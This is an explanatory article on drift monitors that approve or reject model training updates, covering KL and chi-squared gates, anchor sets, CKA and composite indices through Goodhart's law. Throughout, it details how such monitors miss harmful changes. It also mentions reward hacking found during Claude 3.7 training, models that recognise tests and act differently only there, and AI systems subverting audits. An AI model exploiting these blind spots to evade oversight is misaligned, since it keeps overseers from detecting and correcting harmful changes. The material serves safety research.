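# Goodhart's law and drift monitors that approve or reject training updates

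## Training updates that must pass a test

A drift monitor measures how far a machine-learning model has moved from an earlier version of itself. Developers use drift monitors when they train a model further, because an update that teaches the model something new can also make it worse at things it already did well, such as answering old questions correctly or refusing dangerous requests. In some training processes, an update takes effect only if the monitor's score stays under a limit. The score is a proxy for a property that is harder to measure. Goodhart's law, a rule of thumb from monetary economics, implies that once a process selects updates for passing a measurement, passing becomes weaker evidence that the property has survived.

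### The loop

The monitor measures drift from a reference model, which can stay fixed for a whole run or be whichever model last passed the test. A proposer then produces a candidate update, which is a proposed change to the model's weights or configuration. The proposer is usually gradient descent, but it can also be a search over settings, a human developer or an AI agent. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that rewrite their own code and judge each new version with executable tests.

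The monitor compares the candidate model θ′ with the reference, usually by running both on an anchor set (a stored collection of inputs), and returns a score m(θ′). A rule called the gate accepts the whole update if m(θ′) ≤ ε, where ε is a set threshold. If the score is too high, the gate may shrink the update. It tries θ + α(θ′ − θ), where θ is the current model, for values of α between 0 and 1 and keeps the largest α for which the resulting model scores at most ε. If no useful α meets the threshold, the gate rejects the candidate and keeps θ. The proposer then makes its next proposal from the newly accepted model or, after a rejection, from θ again.

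The operator wants to preserve the protected property, and m is only a proxy for it. A false acceptance occurs when an update damages the protected property but still scores below ε. Some gates check an invariant instead of a distance, such as whether the model still refuses every request on a fixed list, but the invariant is also only a proxy. Monitors range from a single divergence to composites such as the Goal Drift Index, which combines several measurements into one number.

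### KL divergence

The commonest distance in this literature is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a reference distribution P and a candidate distribution Q over the same outcomes,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)].

The natural logarithm gives a result in nats; a base-2 logarithm gives bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit.

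Suppose a reference model P refuses a borderline request with probability 0.9, a candidate Q refuses it with probability 0.8, and each complies otherwise. Then the KL divergence D(P‖Q) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.106 − 0.069 = 0.037 nats. Swapping the two models gives D(Q‖P) = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.044 nats. The direction matters more when a behaviour starts out rare. If compliance rises from 0.001 to 0.05, a fiftyfold increase, D(P‖Q) is 0.046 nats and D(Q‖P) is 0.148. A gate with a limit of 0.05 nats would accept that change if it used D(P‖Q) and reject it if it used D(Q‖P).

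### Three gates

The earliest of the three comes from reinforcement learning, in which a policy (the rule that turns observations into actions) improves by trial and reward. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) trained policies for simulated robots and Atari games. Their theory guaranteed that performance would never fall if the objective included a penalty on the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies at any state. The theoretical penalty made the steps very small, so they used a hard limit on the divergence instead. Enforcing that limit at every state was impractical, so they limited the average over states. They could test a limit on the maximum only on a simple pole-balancing task, where it had a similar effect to the limit on the average.

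Each update begins with a search direction s and a quadratic approximation of the divergence, with curvature matrix A. The algorithm uses these to compute the longest step that should keep the divergence within the limit δ, which is β = √(2δ / sᵀAs). Schulman and colleagues set δ to 0.01 in all their experiments. Because the approximation can be wrong, the algorithm then runs a line search. It measures the actual divergence and the estimated improvement at the proposed step, and shrinks the step exponentially until the divergence is within the limit and the objective improves. If a step predicted to give a divergence of 0.01 actually gives 0.016, halving the step reduces the divergence to about 0.004, since for small steps the divergence grows with the square of the length. Without the line search, the algorithm occasionally took large steps that ruined performance. The limit helps optimisation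 by keeping the new policy in a region where the estimate of improvement is fairly trustworthy, but it does not guarantee any particular behaviour.

Hoy and Celik (2025), in *STABLE*, applied the principle to continual fine-tuning, where a language model receives one update after another. Each candidate is a LoRA update (low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of extra weights and merges them into the model) that teaches the open-weight model Qwen-2.5-7B new factual material. They ran twelve sequences of eight edits, using the material from earlier edits as anchors. When a merge exceeded the limit, a binary search looked for a scale between 0.1 and 1 that brought it within the limit, and the gate rejected the edit if the search found none. Of the 84 merges tested after the first edit in each sequence, the gate accepted 60 whole, shrank 15 and rejected 9, with the limit set at 0.7 bits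 per token (about 0.49 nats).

Hoy and Celik also tried a gate based on the share of anchor questions that the model still answered correctly. Over the eight edits, accuracy rose by a total of 0.397 with that gate and 0.154 with the KL gate, although the final models were similar distances from the original (1.39 and 1.56 bits per token). When the KL limit was tightened to 0.5, accuracy fell by 0.201. There were only twelve short runs, so the error bars are wide and the ranking may not hold up, but models with similar measured drift clearly had quite different accuracy.

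A stricter version of this gate can prevent forgetting but reduce accuracy. In *Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors*, Ariq and Shahid (2026) keep the anchors out of candidate training, score each candidate by its worst anchor instead of the average, and commit the largest of twenty step sizes that stays within 0.05 nats. In a small test on smartphone motion data, forgetting fell from 1.01 percentage points to zero, and final accuracy fell from 93.04% to 88.48%. Rejecting every update after the first also prevented forgetting, but final accuracy was 84.42%. Because a model can keep drift low by learning nothing, Ariq and Shahid want a separate test of usefulness alongside the gate.

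The third gate uses many audits instead of a single score. Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a way to build AI systems of roughly human-expert ability without a full theory of alignment, meaning how to make them pursue what their developers intend. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model and audit it at several points with many methods in parallel, such as inspecting its internal representations and prompting it outside the usual assistant format. If an audit finds a sign of misalignment, they look for the likely cause, rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary, change the process and try again. They repeat this until the audits find no such signs, or change plans if the attempts keep failing in the same way. They continue monitoring after release and look for the cause of any substantial warning sign.

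The proposal depends on the hypothesis that the loop will probably end after a fairly small number of rounds and that the final model is very likely to be aligned. Goodhart's law is relevant to the second part of this hypothesis.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In a 1975 paper on British monetary management, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that any regular pattern in statistics tends to break down when someone uses it "for control purposes". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) quotes the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

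*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a regulator who cares about a goal G but can act only on a metric M, and who permits only states in which M exceeds a threshold. A drift gate works the same way with the inequality reversed, permitting only updates that score below ε. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which the relation between metric and goal can then collapse.

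- Regressional: the metric is the goal plus noise, M = G + error, and selecting on the metric also selects on the noise. Some updates pass a drift monitor only because the sampled anchors happened to miss the damage.
- Extremal: selection moves the system into a region where the old relation no longer holds. An operator learns from ordinary fine-tuning runs that low KL goes with intact refusals, then relies on the same limit for an unusual update of a kind that those runs never produced.
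- Causal: someone intervenes in a way that changes the metric, or its link to the goal. A developer adds the anchor prompts to the training data, and the model's answers to them stay put while its answers to everything else move.
- Adversarial: another agent with different goals exploits the metric. A model recognises the anchor prompts as a test and behaves like the reference model only there.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) treats regressional error as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayesian reasoning can discount the expected noise, and extremal failure as harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation gets stronger. Discounting does not remove the noise, though, and Manheim and Garrabrant hold that every inexact metric is subject to regressional error. The harm depends on how the errors are distributed. In the simple model M = G + error, where M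 is the metric and G is the goal, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* derives only a weak effect when the errors are normally distributed. When they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, metric and goal become negatively correlated among the top-scoring cases. A small typical error is therefore little reassurance if a drift monitor is occasionally wrong by a very large amount.

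### Where the pressure comes from

In a training process, pressure on a monitor has four sources: gradients, selection among candidates, developers' choices and the trained model's own behaviour.

A monitor's score influences training most directly through gradients. When the score is a term in the loss, or a constraint that the optimiser differentiates, each training step carries information about how every weight affects the score. Trust region policy optimisation uses such information even before its line search, because the curvature of the divergence shapes the search direction. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a variant, proximal policy optimisation, that replaces the hard constraint with a penalty or a clipped objective. Training against a monitor can follow any direction in weight space that lowers the score, including directions that do nothing to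 protect what the monitor is meant to protect.

Even without a gradient, a proposer that tries many updates and keeps those that pass will keep some bad updates that the monitor wrongly approves. Each pass-or-fail answer carries at most one bit, so the pressure per decision is weaker than with a gradient, but it accumulates. Ariq and Shahid acknowledge that repeated accept-or-reject decisions leak information about their anchors even though candidate training never uses them. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) shows how naturally repeated attempts arise. Its system fine-tunes small language models and rolls back updates that lower accuracy. It rolled back one update after 17 added training examples lowered a model's accuracy on the CLINC150 benchmark from 99.3% to 98.5%. On ARC-Challenge, another benchmark, the system tried more data, a larger adapter or a lower learning rate in five consecutive iterations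 and discarded all five results. If one had passed, an operator would have had reason to ask whether the model had improved or the update had passed by chance.

Developers apply similar pressure when they change a training recipe after seeing a monitor's results. During the development of Claude 3.7, evaluations of partly trained versions found reward hacking on coding tasks, where the model exploited the scoring instead of solving the problem. Anthropic partly mitigated this by adjusting the fine-tuning. Such an adjustment may remove the cause or only what the evaluation can detect, and the evaluation's result looks the same in both cases. The bumpers essay acknowledges that every round of its loop puts some selection pressure on the audits. It guesses that an excellent and varied set might withstand thousands of rounds and that two or three audits might fail within a handful, but neither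 figure comes from an experiment. The same problem can arise when developers choose a threshold after seeing results. Hoy and Celik evaluated each gate at two limits and featured the better result, a common practice in research, whereas Ariq and Shahid require developers to fix the limit before they inspect final test results. Incentives make the problem worse. Manheim and Garrabrant use the name "cobra effect" for cases in which a reward for a metric leads people to manufacture it, after a supposed colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed the snakes. A team that earns credit for each update that passes has a similar incentive to produce passing updates, whether or not they are good.

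By contrast, a trained model may change its behaviour in response to the test. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set this possibility aside, reasoning that the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate a proxy, and cautioned that its results might not hold for stronger ones. Ariq and Shahid also exclude malicious candidates that detect auditing. Anthropic does plan for such a model. Its essay argues that no system in the intended range of ability could subvert about six largely independent audits at once, but concedes that the argument is weaker for systems well beyond human level at reasoning about AI safety.

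### Models that learn while in use

Developers have usually trained a language model, frozen its weights, evaluated it and then released it, so the evaluation describes the released model until the next version arrives. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers a coding assistant that keeps updating its weights during use, learning from which suggestions users accept or correct. Over six months, it may pick up exploitation techniques from security researchers who discuss vulnerabilities for good reasons. It may also refuse less often, because users who push back against a refusal often turn out to be legitimate and the updates favour satisfied users. The original evaluation then no longer describes the model, even though nobody attacked it or approved a new version. The operator cannot simply isolate the safety training from these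 updates, because it is stored in the same weights as everything else.

Fine-tuning experiments have found alignment drift. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) examined which training samples cause it during continual fine-tuning. Filtering out samples with large gradients preserved alignment strongly in Qwen models but only modestly in Llama 3.1. Better training data therefore helps, but the updated model still needs to be checked.

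Requiring each training update to pass a test restores the point of review that a release date used to provide. Oxford AIGI suggests drift bounds, under which a deployed model must stay within some measurable distance of its evaluated state and a larger move triggers a new evaluation. Oxford AIGI acknowledges that the proposal is undeveloped, and in January 2026 it judged that continual learning at scale was still some way off for frontier models. Testing every update would also put the monitor under far more pressure than a release process does, because a model with quarterly releases faces four decisions a year, while one that updates every hour faces 8,760. If the evaluations enter the data the model learns from, it may learn to pass them without becoming safer.

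## What drift metrics measure and which changes they miss

A gate can reject an update only if the update moves the metric, however often the gate runs. Each drift metric reduces the difference between two models to one number or a few, and some harmful changes barely affect the result. An ordinary update can cause such a change by accident, even if no one has optimised against the monitor. Drift metrics also miss faults that the candidate shares with the reference model. If both give the same dangerous advice, the measured drift is zero.

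### Weight distance

The metric that takes the least compute is the length of the change in weights, ‖θ′ − θ‖, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It requires no anchors or model runs, but it is only loosely related to behaviour. For example, an update that swaps two hidden units along with all their connections can change the weights a lot while leaving every output the same.

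A very small weight change can also do a lot of damage. Suppose a model's probability of refusing a prompt is the logistic function of a score w·x, where x is the model's internal representation of the prompt and has norm 100. An update that moves w by 0.05 directly against x lowers the score by 5. If the score was 2.5, the probability of refusal falls from 92% to 8%. An update of the same size at right angles to x has no effect on that prompt, even though the weight distance is also 0.05.

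Elastic Weight Consolidation, one of the older defences against forgetting that Hoy and Celik list, scales each weight's contribution to the distance by its importance. Its penalty is proportional to Σ Fᵢ(θ′ᵢ − θᵢ)², where Fᵢ estimates how strongly the model's outputs on earlier data depend on weight i. This is much closer to a measure of behaviour than unweighted distance is. But Fᵢ is an average over the earlier data, so a weight that matters only for a rare kind of prompt has a small Fᵢ, and an update can change that weight with little penalty.

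### Output divergence on anchors

Comparing outputs directly avoids counting weight changes that don't affect them. But most gates average the KL divergence over the anchor inputs, and this average can stay small even when the outputs change a lot on a few inputs.

Suppose an update changes a model's behaviour by 5 nats on one input in 1,000 and does not change it on the others. That is a large change, equivalent to the probability of refusal falling from 99% to about 0.6%. But the mean divergence over all inputs is only 5/1,000 = 0.005 nats, so if the limit is 0.05 nats, the update passes at a tenth of the limit.

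The change is even harder to detect because an operator has only a sample of inputs. The chance that 256 random anchors include at least one affected input is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁶, or about 23%. One affected anchor raises the sample mean to only 5/256, or about 0.02 nats. The mean exceeds 0.05 only if the sample contains three or more affected inputs, which happens about 0.2% of the time. The operator would need about 3,000 random anchors for a 95% chance of including even one affected input.

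Averaging over the tokens of an answer dilutes a change in the same way. A 5-nat difference on only the first token of a 200-token answer averages to 0.025 nats per token, even though that token may determine whether the model complies.

Researchers can also lose important cases when they clean their data. Hoy and Celik excluded KL values more than five standard deviations from the median from their reported drift figures. They traced these extremes to single tokens that the reference model almost never produced and the adapted model produced much more readily. Excluding them is reasonable for summarising typical drift in a study of factual recall, but they are the most useful data for a safety monitor because they can reveal answers that the old model almost never gave and the new one gives readily.

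### A limit on the worst anchor

Ariq and Shahid's worst-anchor gate, Certified Anchor-Based Adaptation (CABA), avoids the averaging problem. In the example above, a single affected anchor would score 5 nats and block the update, so the chance of rejection rises from 0.2% to 23%. In the other 77% of cases, the anchors include no affected input.

Ariq and Shahid prove a bound for inputs outside the anchor set, which holds for a single update under two assumptions. One is coverage: every protected input lies within a distance ρ of some anchor, measured in the model's representation space. The other is smoothness: the divergence between the two models changes by at most L for each unit of distance. If every anchor scores at most ε, the divergence on any protected input is then at most

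ε + Lρ.

The bound holds because the divergence is at most ε at the nearest anchor and can increase by at most Lρ within a distance ρ of it. With ε = 0.05, ρ = 0.1 and L = 0.5, the bound is 0.10 nats. With L = 50, it is 5.05 nats, which would allow the change in the example.

The result therefore depends mainly on the smoothness assumption, which is least plausible for the changes that matter most. If an update makes a model comply only when a prompt contains a certain phrase, the divergence rises sharply between otherwise similar prompts. For example, if a prompt has a divergence of 5 nats and lies 0.1 from an anchor with a divergence of 0.05, L must be at least 49.5. L also depends on the pair of models, so an operator cannot reuse its value for the next candidate. Ariq and Shahid derive a formula for L when the model is a linear classifier, but warn that for more complex models, the steepest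 gradient in a sample is not a valid upper limit on L.

Covering the protected inputs also takes many anchors. If the inputs are divided into N small regions, each containing at least a share μ of ordinary traffic, Ariq and Shahid show that ln(N/δ)/μ random anchors are enough to put one in every region with probability 1 − δ. For 1,000 regions, a share of 0.001 and δ = 0.05, that is about 9,900 anchors, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with the dimension of the representation. They recommend adding known hazards to the anchor set because a random sample may never include them.

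Ariq and Shahid's experiment tests the gate but not the bound, whose value is unknown because they estimated neither ρ nor L. A linear classifier learned to recognise six activities from 561 smartphone measurements, training on five groups of people in turn. The gate prevented forgetting but reduced final accuracy to 88.48%. Tightening its limit from 0.05 to 0.02 nats lowered accuracy to 86.17% without reducing forgetting. Replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier groups into training, reached 93.17% accuracy with 0.85 points of forgetting. The small preprint used three random seeds and no language model, and it did not compare CABA with other gates on the same candidates.

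Even a valid bound on each output may not limit the outcome of a long task. For a task of H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, Ariq and Shahid bound the change in average reward by √(Hκ/2), where κ = ε + Lρ. With perfect coverage, κ is 0.05, so the bound for a ten-step task is 0.5, half the possible range. At 40 steps the bound is 1, which any possible change would satisfy.

### Heavy tails

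More anchors would not solve every problem, because a change with a small KL divergence can still have an enormous average effect. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to get high scores from a reward model fitted to human judgements. Developers usually add a KL penalty to keep the trained model near its starting point, partly because they hope the reward model's errors are small there.

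As in the model M = G + error above, the reward model's score is an answer's true value plus an error. A result by Kwa and colleagues depends on how often that error is very large. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. They show that for any heavy-tailed distribution, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily high average and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original.

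The construction moves a little probability to the extreme outcomes. Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the reference model, for t of 1 or more. The average error is then 1.5. Suppose a candidate exceeds t with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves as before. Its average error is about 16, regardless of t. The table gives D(Q‖P), the divergence of the candidate Q from the reference P, which is the usual direction in RLHF. The last column gives the chi-squared divergence, which is used in the next part of the argument.

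| t | Reference exceeds t | Candidate exceeds t | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10⁶ | 1 in 10 | 1.06 | 10⁴ |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10¹² | 1 in 1,000 | 0.020 | 10⁶ |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10⁸ |

A gate with a limit of 0.05 nats would accept the candidates in the last two rows. With the models in the other order, as in CABA, the divergence is even smaller, at 0.001 nats in the second row. KL is so low because making an outcome more likely adds to it only with the logarithm of the increase, while the outcome becomes rarer down the table. If the error had an exponential tail, e⁻ᵗ, the same change would produce a KL of about 10 nats in every row. Kwa and colleagues prove that for light-tailed distributions, a limit on KL does limit the average.

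The theorem holds for any heavy-tailed quantity, so it applies to harm as well as reward. If nearly all of a model's outputs are harmless and a very few are extremely harmful, limiting KL may not usefully limit expected harm. Kwa and colleagues obtain a similar result without KL, by selecting outcomes whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value of the selected outcomes back to the average for all outcomes.

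These theorems show that bad low-KL policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would both keep rising under a fixed penalty, possibly along with true value. They are more pessimistic about a cap on KL, where they expect true value to end up near the starting model's. They also prove that if error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty can raise true value indefinitely. They acknowledge that real errors seem to violate the independence assumption.

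Measurements of two open reward models found little sign of heavy tails. Scores were roughly normal for 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model and, with a smaller reward model, for 30,000 random sequences. One other test was ambiguous. A search for adversarial text also failed to find a way to raise the score much with little drift. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have added 13.35 nats of drift and raised the average score by less than 0.03. This is fairly good evidence that those reward models did not have heavy-tailed scores, but it does not show how the harm from a deployed model's outputs is distributed.

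### Chi-squared divergence

The chi-squared divergence of a candidate Q from a reference P is the average of Q/P − 1 over the candidate's outputs. KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio. If an output goes from 10 times to 1,000 times as likely under the candidate as under the reference, its contribution per occurrence triples in KL and rises about a hundredfold in chi-squared. The table shows this difference, with KL falling from row to row while chi-squared rises.

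By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an update can change the average of any quantity by at most σ√χ², where σ is the quantity's standard deviation under the reference model. A limit on chi-squared therefore limits expected harm whenever harm has a finite standard deviation. In the example, σ is 0.87, so a chi-squared limit of 1 would allow the average to rise by at most 0.87 instead of 15.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this property to limit reward hacking. They assume that the proxy reward and the true reward have a correlation r across the situations a base policy encounters. They then prove that

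true gain ≥ (1/r) [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)],

with each gain in standard deviations of its reward under the base policy. If r = 0.8, the proxy gain is 1 and chi-squared is 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If chi-squared is 4, the guaranteed figure is −0.25, and the policy may be worse than the base policy.

Chi-squared in this formula compares occupancy measures, which record how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. Most KL penalties compare only the choice of action in each situation. Small differences in action can add up to very different outcomes. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy by the action-based metric, but patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action distributions can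 guarantee an improvement in true reward.

They trained policies on flawed rewards in five settings and scored them with a separate true reward. The table shows median results over five runs for the best penalty strength in three of the settings; higher is better.

| Training | Insulin dosing (thousands) | Pandemic restrictions | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | −12.26 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −599.0 | −29.57 | 9.16 |
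| KL on actions | −73.4 | −12.20 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −74.8 | −12.29 | 16.94 |
| KL on situations and actions | −48.9 | −11.73 | – |
| Chi-squared on situations and actions | −47.6 | −11.17 | – |

Comparing occupancy measures instead of actions made more difference than replacing KL with chi-squared. In the RLHF test, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing occupancy measures because each answer is a single decision that leads to no later situations. Chi-squared's advantage over KL in that test was smaller than the spread between KL runs. In the pandemic simulation, the best result (−10.24) came from KL on situations alone. The experiments support measuring which situations an agent reaches, while the support for chi-squared comes more from the theorem.

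Chi-squared is also harder to measure. Laidlaw and colleagues could not compute occupancy divergences exactly, so they trained a second network to estimate them, which adds estimation error to the monitor. A few very large ratios can dominate the chi-squared value, and a modest sample will usually miss them and underestimate it. In the second row of the table of heavy tails, a sample of 256 outputs from the candidate would include an extreme one only about 23% of the time.

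### Internal representations

A monitor can also compare the two models' internal activations to look for changes that may not yet show in the anchors' outputs. The most common metric for this is centred kernel alignment (CKA). The monitor runs both models on the same n inputs and records the activations of one layer. For each model, it then builds an n × n table of how similar those activations are for each pair of inputs. CKA measures how closely the two tables agree, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical up to a constant factor).

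CKA uses only similarities between inputs, so it stays at exactly 1 when all the activations are rotated or multiplied by a constant. *POUR* (2025), a paper on removing knowledge from models, treats these invariances as a strength because training randomness often produces such differences. They are a weakness in a gate because the next layer's weights are tuned to particular activation directions. If an update rotates one layer's activations without changing the next layer's weights, the model can fail completely while CKA at the rotated layer stays at 1.

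CKA can also be insensitive to lost information. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted principal components, the directions along which activations vary, from the last layer of the language model BERT, starting with the smallest. They counted a change as detectable if it exceeded the usual difference between two networks trained from different random starts. CKA did not pass this threshold until they had deleted 97% of the components. By then, the accuracy of a simple sentiment classifier trained on the layer had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing would score 50%. Another metric, orthogonal Procrustes distance, measures the difference that remains after the rotation that best aligns the two sets of activations. It passed the threshold when 85% of the components were gone and accuracy was 70%. Ding and colleagues also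 found a set of cases in which none of their metrics predicted differences in behaviour better than chance.

Drift metrics can also raise false alarms. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2022), Davari, Horoi and colleagues started with two identical representations and moved a single input in one of them far from the others, as the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) recounts. CKA fell almost to zero, although the classes remained as easy to separate as before. The distant input dominates its model's similarity table, so the agreement among the other inputs has little effect on the score. Davari and colleagues could also adjust several layers to produce CKA values chosen in advance, with almost no effect on the model's function. A proposer that trained against a CKA monitor could do the same.

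CKA can also be high for unrelated representations when the anchor set is small. If a layer has many more dimensions than there are inputs, every input is far more similar to itself than to any other, so the two tables agree because of their diagonals. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.976 for unrelated random representations with 200 inputs and 8,192 dimensions. This matches a rough calculation for random activations, which gives an expected CKA of d/(d + n) for d dimensions and n inputs. With 256 anchors, the same formula gives 0.97, so a gate that required a CKA of 0.95 could pass a layer with no relation to the original. A debiased version of CKA, described in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), largely removes this error, but it does not help detect the lost components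 or the single moved input.

### Behavioural tests

An operator who can test the protected property directly, even on a limited list of prompts, has less need to infer it from distance. Hoy and Celik compared three metrics by running the same editing procedure with each. The accuracy gate measures the drop in correct answers to anchor questions, as graded by another language model. The confidence gate measures the rise in bits per token when each model scores its own answers; a rise of 0.08 means the new model assigns its tokens about 95% of the old probability on average. The KL gate measures divergence on the tokens the adapted model generates. The accuracy change in the table is a sum over eight edits.

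| Gate and limit | Accepted whole | Shrunk | Rejected | Accuracy change | Final KL (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 7% | 43 | 41 | 0 | +0.397 | 1.39 |
| Accuracy, 10% | 51 | 33 | 0 | +0.330 | 1.46 |
| Confidence, 0.08 | 34 | 50 | 0 | +0.216 | 1.35 |
| Confidence, 0.06 | 23 | 59 | 2 | +0.147 | 1.84 |
| KL, 0.7 | 60 | 15 | 9 | +0.154 | 1.56 |
| KL, 0.5 | 42 | 25 | 17 | −0.201 | 1.46 |

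The accuracy gate shrank between a third and a half of the updates and rejected none, while the KL gate shrank fewer and rejected several. The totals for the 10% accuracy gate and the stricter KL gate differed by more than half a point, although both had the same final divergence of 1.46 bits per token. The accuracy gate had an advantage because it measured nearly the same thing as the final evaluation. These results suggest that a direct test is better than a distance when a test exists, but they don't show what to use for a property that nobody knows how to test.

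Each of the two alternatives to KL can also miss a harmful change. The accuracy gate compares totals, so it measures no drop when a model loses ten correct answers and gains ten others. If the lost answers concern drug interactions and the new ones concern football, the update has done harm that the score doesn't show. Under the confidence gate, each model scores its own answers and any gain in confidence counts as no drift, so the gate passes an update that replaces hesitant correct answers with confident false ones.

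Tests of refusals have similar limits. A monitor that checks only a model's most likely response records no change if the probability of refusal falls from 99% to 70%, although users who sample answers will get compliance 30 times as often. KL on the same prompt would be 0.31 nats, well above a 0.05 limit. If a model refuses all 500 dangerous prompts in a random sample, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6% at the usual 95% confidence level. This bound does not apply if a developer picked the prompts by hand.

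### Composite indices

Since each metric misses different changes, combining several is a natural idea. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, built the Goal Drift Index to monitor a model that repeatedly tries to improve its work. The index is a weighted sum of four differences between a task's original answer and its latest one:

- Semantic drift, with a weight of 0.38, is the distance between the answers' embeddings (vectors that represent their meaning). It is 0 for vectors pointing the same way, 0.5 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites.
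- Distributional drift, with a weight of 0.29, is the Wasserstein distance between the baseline and recent embeddings, which measures how far one collection of points must move to match the other.
- Structural drift, with a weight of 0.21, covers features such as length, number of lines and use of lists or code blocks.
- Lexical drift, with a weight of 0.12, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between word frequencies, a symmetric relative of KL.

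A run stops if the index exceeds 0.44 or if an answer satisfies none of its explicit constraints, such as valid Python syntax or no fabricated facts. Sahoo and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, for up to 20 cycles on each of 189 tasks, 63 from each of three benchmarks.

| Domain | Quality before | Quality after | Relative gain | Mean index | Constraints satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
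| Code (HumanEval) | 0.672 | 0.795 | 18.3% | 0.320 | 100% |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0.678 | 0.704 | 3.8% | 0.354 | 98.7% |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.689 | 0.805 | 16.8% | 0.330 | 100% |

Sahoo and colleagues describe their procedure as recursive self-improvement and use a new model symbol for each cycle. But the procedure turns feedback on one answer into a prompt for the next, with no weight update. The experiment therefore measures drift between successive answers from what appears to be the same model, which is only indirect evidence about a monitor that approves or rejects training updates.

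The truthfulness results show how an index can miss a specific harm. Sahoo and colleagues counted 170 constraint violations in that domain, 91 of them fabrications, but its average index stayed well below the threshold, partly because of how the index weights its components. An answer whose embedding became unrelated to the original would add only 0.19 for semantic drift, and the maximum lexical drift would add another 0.12. The total of 0.31 would still pass unless the structure or the wider distribution also changed. A false answer that kept the same layout and most of the same words would score much lower, and a correct answer rewritten at a different length could score higher.

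The threshold and weights come from a small calibration set. Its size is 18 tasks with three cycles each (54 observations) in the results section, but only six tasks in the description of the method. The convergence figures also conflict. One passage gives the share of tasks that converged as 27.5%, or 173 of 189, which is actually 91.5%. The share is 91.5% in another passage and 91.0% in the summary table, while a figure caption gives 72.5% as the share that did not converge. The low average drift is also less impressive than it seems, because the procedure stops any run that crosses the threshold and Sahoo and colleagues did not run a comparison without the monitor.

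Nobody in the experiment optimised against the index by training on its score or searching for harmful answers that would pass, though the improvement prompt included drift analysis, which gave the model some information about the index. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that a system designed to evade detection might succeed. Combining metrics should make accidental drift harder to miss, but a weighted sum lets a low score on one component offset a high score on another.

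### Stale probes and recognisable tests

A metric can stop being useful as the model and its uses change. A refusal test written for a chatbot has no prompts about the email account or code repository that a later version can control, so its score stays perfect even as the risk grows. Ariq and Shahid recommend refreshing anchors when sensors, prompts, tools or the underlying model change, because the old anchors may no longer cover the inputs that matter. An outdated anchor can also block an update that corrects a bad answer. The drawback of replacing anchors is that scores from before and after the change are no longer directly comparable.

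Output-based metrics also assume that a model behaves the same way on the anchors as it does elsewhere. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) compares violations of this assumption to the software that Volkswagen used to detect emissions tests and run its engines more cleanly during them. Ferrara defines a model as having a defeat device if some feature of the input distinguishes tests from real use, the model's behaviour has an undeclared dependence on that feature, and this dependence improves its test score. The definition does not require intent, so it covers mechanisms that emerged in training as well as those a developer installed.

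## Why optimising under a monitored constraint selects for the monitor's errors

Drift monitors miss some harmful changes even when nobody is trying to evade them. Optimisation makes these misses more common among accepted updates. Even without information about the monitor's weaknesses, a proposer that searches for large training gains under a limit on measured drift will tend to find updates whose drift the monitor understates.

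The proposer's problem is to find the update u that does the following:

maximise gain(u), subject to measured drift(u) ≤ ε.

The operator cares about real drift, meaning damage to the protected property. Real drift equals measured drift plus the monitor's error, so an update accepted under the threshold ε can have real drift of up to ε plus that error. If gain rises with real drift, as when users rate a model higher for refusing less, the accepted updates with the most gain tend to be those whose drift the monitor underestimates most.

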